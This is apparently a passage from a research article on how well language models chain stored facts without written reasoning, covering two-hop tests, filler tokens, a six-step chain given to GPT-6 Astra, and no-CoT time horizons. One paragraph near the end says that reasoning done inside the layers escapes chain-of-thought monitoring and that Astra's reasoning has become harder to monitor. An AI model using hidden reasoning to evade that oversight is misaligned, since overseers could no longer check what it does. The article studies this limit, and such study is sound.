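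These scores cover all the questions, including those where the model didn't know one of the facts. When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed better known, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, so weak recall explains a good part of its failures. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell slightly, from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini gains little from easier facts because it is unusually good at recalling obscure award winners.

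Google offers no way to switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt began the model's reply for it and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would inflate its scores.

### Adding two facts and then looking up a third

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. He turned this into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market. The easier one was whether by 2026 a model could add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right 128 times out of 128.

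The harder question asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 got this wrong all 128 times. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

Greenblatt built a larger set of questions of both kinds and reports each model's best setting:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 85.7% | 89.0% |
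| Recall two numbers, add them and name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The order of the steps is a more likely reason for the drop than poor recall of the last fact, since the elements' atomic numbers are among the best-known facts in chemistry. A model can look up both numbers at the same time, as the small transformers did when they compared two entities, but it can look up the element only after it has the sum. By then it may have few layers left.

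Recalling more facts in parallel also lowers accuracy. When Greenblatt asked models to add as many as ten recalled numbers, they did worse than he expected, though still better than on chains with the same number of facts.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count to 300, contain nothing about the question, but they give the model more positions to compute at. Each token has its own vector, which passes through all the layers and can take in information from the question. The position that produces the answer can then read from these vectors.

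Filler tokens don't make the network deeper. When a model writes out a bridge entity, the result from its upper layers goes back into the first layer as a new token. Filler is the same for every question, so it carries no intermediate result back, and the whole chain of lookups still has to fit into one pass through the layers. The extra positions may let a model look up several candidates at once or find the bridge entity a few layers earlier, but this is a guess.

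The best evidence on the mechanism comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to give the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. It helped only when it came after the question, as expected if the models use it to work on the question.

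They looked at the layers most closely on sums of two atomic numbers:

1. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek read directly from the question. With filler, it read much less from the question and more from the filler, which in turn read from the question.
2. The logit lens recovered the first atomic number at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.
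3. When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. It had recalled the facts and failed to combine them.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the filler, using pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They replaced what the model had stored at the filler positions of one question with what it had stored for the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. So the filler positions hold information the model uses, although most answers didn't switch.

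None of these tasks chains two stored facts. Finding the last letter of a city's name requires spelling, and the other tasks involve arithmetic. The evidence therefore explains how filler can hold a bridge, but only suggests how filler helped Gemini 3 Pro on Greenblatt's chains.

Extra computation may not be the only reason filler helps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplication, multi-step arithmetic and counting variables in code. They found gains of up to 13 percentage points, which varied with the model, the task and the kind of filler. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B still benefited when the filler tokens were blocked from attending to any earlier text, so the model can't have used them to work on the question. In a larger Qwen model, using lists of animals or fruits as filler cut multiplication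 accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, partly because the model stopped giving short answers.

Repeating the question worked about as well as filler in Greenblatt's tests. When a model first processes "What element has atomic number", it hasn't yet reached the mention of Tesla, but when those words are repeated, it can process them using the whole question. Repeats may also help the model adapt to the task. With no worked examples, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% of the two-number sums right, and 84.7% when the question appeared five times, which is about what it scored with examples. Greenblatt doesn't know why repetition had this effect.

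### Shortening a chain link by link

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That month a researcher wrote 24 new questions, most of which required chaining facts together, and put them to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, for a total of 540 answers per model. The researcher told the models to give the final answer as the first token, and OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

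The longest chain starts from Albert Einstein's birth city and takes six steps:

1. Find the city.
2. Find the longest river that flows through it.
3. Find the national capital farthest downstream on that river.
4. Find the inventor whose name that capital's international airport bears.
5. Count the letters in the inventor's surname.
6. Name the element with that atomic number.

The researcher then shortened the chain from the front by giving away one intermediate answer at a time:

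| The question starts from | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess the right one from the end of the question alone. Astra's accuracy depended on where the chain started, so it can't have relied entirely on such guesses. Accuracy dropped most when Einstein's birthplace was added to the chain. That birthplace is well known, so the length of the chain probably mattered more there than the difficulty of the fact. The difference between 62% and 70% is small enough to be due to chance.

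In another pair of questions, adding links did not lower Astra's accuracy. The models had to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right every time, and Sol was always wrong. When the question described sake as the national drink of the country with a red disc on its white flag, Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right once in 20 attempts. But the Japanese flag, sake and rice are so closely associated that a model could go straight from the flag to the grain. The number of links in a question is therefore only an upper limit on the number of hops a model needs.

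The researcher puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. These figures are a rough impression from a small test of only two models on hand-picked questions, with no error bars. Asking one question 20 times measures how consistently a model answers that question, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others. Still, the gap between the two models on the questions in the table is far too large to be noise, and new questions are unlikely to have been in the training data.

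### Chains whose facts are in the prompt

Models can follow much longer chains when they don't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 the same kind of question but gave it a table for each hop, such as a list of physics laureates by year, so it only had to find a matching entry in the text each time. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

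*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by a large group including Greenblatt, has a similar task in its test suite. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise its results in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Think Fast* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on tasks from 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, and on this trend would reach about seven minutes by 2028.

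Astra passed that mark within three months. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, members of the same team put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks they ran, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it fails. They had to add 10 imaginary benchmarks of long tasks and assume Astra would score zero on them. Without these, the estimate was two and a half hours, which they consider too high.

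On n-hop lookup, one of the saturated benchmarks, GPT-5.5 got 63% of the questions right and Astra got 100%, including chains of ten hops. The benchmark's name suggests that the links are in the prompt, as in Greenblatt's tables. That would help explain why Astra got a perfect score here but only 20% on a six-step chain that began with Einstein's birthplace. The perfect score is evidence that Astra can join long chains of facts, but if the links are in the prompt, it doesn't measure how well Astra retrieves facts from its weights.

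The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When the models answered competition problems without written steps, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. Competition problems also require much more than recalling facts.

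### Loops, training or better recall

The jump on chains of real facts has at least three possible causes, and OpenAI has published too little about Astra to decide between them.

The first is recurrent depth, which would let a second hop use facts stored in any of the looped layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, traces the claim that Astra uses such loops to a report that the technology publication The Information published just before the model's release.

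OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded on X that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm. In that post he neither confirmed nor denied that the models use loops. Kahn also writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of loops. That would amount to a confirmation, but Kahn is paraphrasing them. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka considers loops likely but not officially confirmed. He points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well.

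A factor of two would be enough for one full extra run of the layers. Raschka describes an open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 layers twice, making it as deep as a 44-layer model. If one run can manage two or three hops, as Sol apparently can, two runs might manage four to six, and Astra's results fall in that range. This calculation is loose, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep Sol is, and doubling the depth with ordinary layers instead of a second run wouldn't give the second half access to facts stored in the first. The small looped models also needed the right training, and some failed on facts they had never combined even though every run could access those facts.

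The second possible cause is scale and better training. Raschka thinks Astra's general gains come mainly from improved training methods and data, and that loops might add a little. Models had already become better at chaining facts between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, before anyone reported loops in them, though Google has not published Gemini's full design either. Allen-Zhu, whose largest transformers had only begun to join two facts, expects joining three to need even larger training runs. Scale doesn't easily explain the sudden break from a trend that had held since 2019, and it doesn't explain why Opus 4 beat its successor.

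The third possible explanation is better recall. A model that retrieves each fact more reliably will get more chains right even if its ability to join facts hasn't changed. With a 90% chance of success at each of five steps, a model gets 59% of chains right, and with 98% it gets 90%. Opus 4 did much better when the facts were easier to recall. The September test can't rule this out for Astra, because its shortest questions already had two hops and it didn't test the single facts separately. Astra also improved by 37 points on the n-hop lookup task. If that task supplies its facts in the prompt, better recall can't be the only cause.

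Testing each single fact alongside the chains would show how much of the gap between Sol and Astra comes from recall. Measuring the effect of loops would require two models with the same training and number of layer runs, one looped and one not. Anyone can already run Greenblatt's questions on Nanbeige, but at three billion weights it might get almost none of them right, whatever its design. Allen-Zhu's conventional models of that size couldn't even join two facts from the prompt.

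How well models reason without written steps matters for more than accuracy, because companies read a model's chain of thought to check what it is doing, and steps taken inside the layers don't appear there. Allen-Zhu notes that a model that manages two hops for each step it writes down could also get up to twice as far with a chain of thought of the same length. OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought are shorter and less informative than Sol's and that monitoring them has become harder. Pachocki denies that changes in architecture are the reason.

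### Facts that training never combined

A right answer to one of Greenblatt's questions is good evidence that a model joined stored facts, because the model's training text almost certainly didn't state the whole conclusion and guessing rarely works. These results therefore support two of the three claims in the parametric-knowledge assumption, that the best commercial models can recall stored facts and that they can join them, though they do neither reliably.

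These results provide little evidence on the third claim, that a model can join facts that no training text ever combined. The dataset makes it unlikely that any text linked Tesla's age at death (86) to radon, but many texts probably use "the element with atomic number 86" or the laureate in a given year as the second step of some other question. Such questions are probably comparable to the in-distribution questions about the invented graphs, which a standard transformer can learn to answer.

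For a model like Astra, even a complete copy of the web pages and books in its training text would not be enough to show that a combination of facts was absent from training. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on chains of thought that the models write themselves, and these may combine many facts that no human text combined.

A cleaner test would be to fine-tune such a model on invented facts in separate documents, as in the test where GPT-4o scored zero. If Astra passed, that would support the third claim in a way that no score on real facts can. It would also help explain the jump, because running the layers an extra time should let a model retrieve a newly stored fact at the second hop, while better recall should not.
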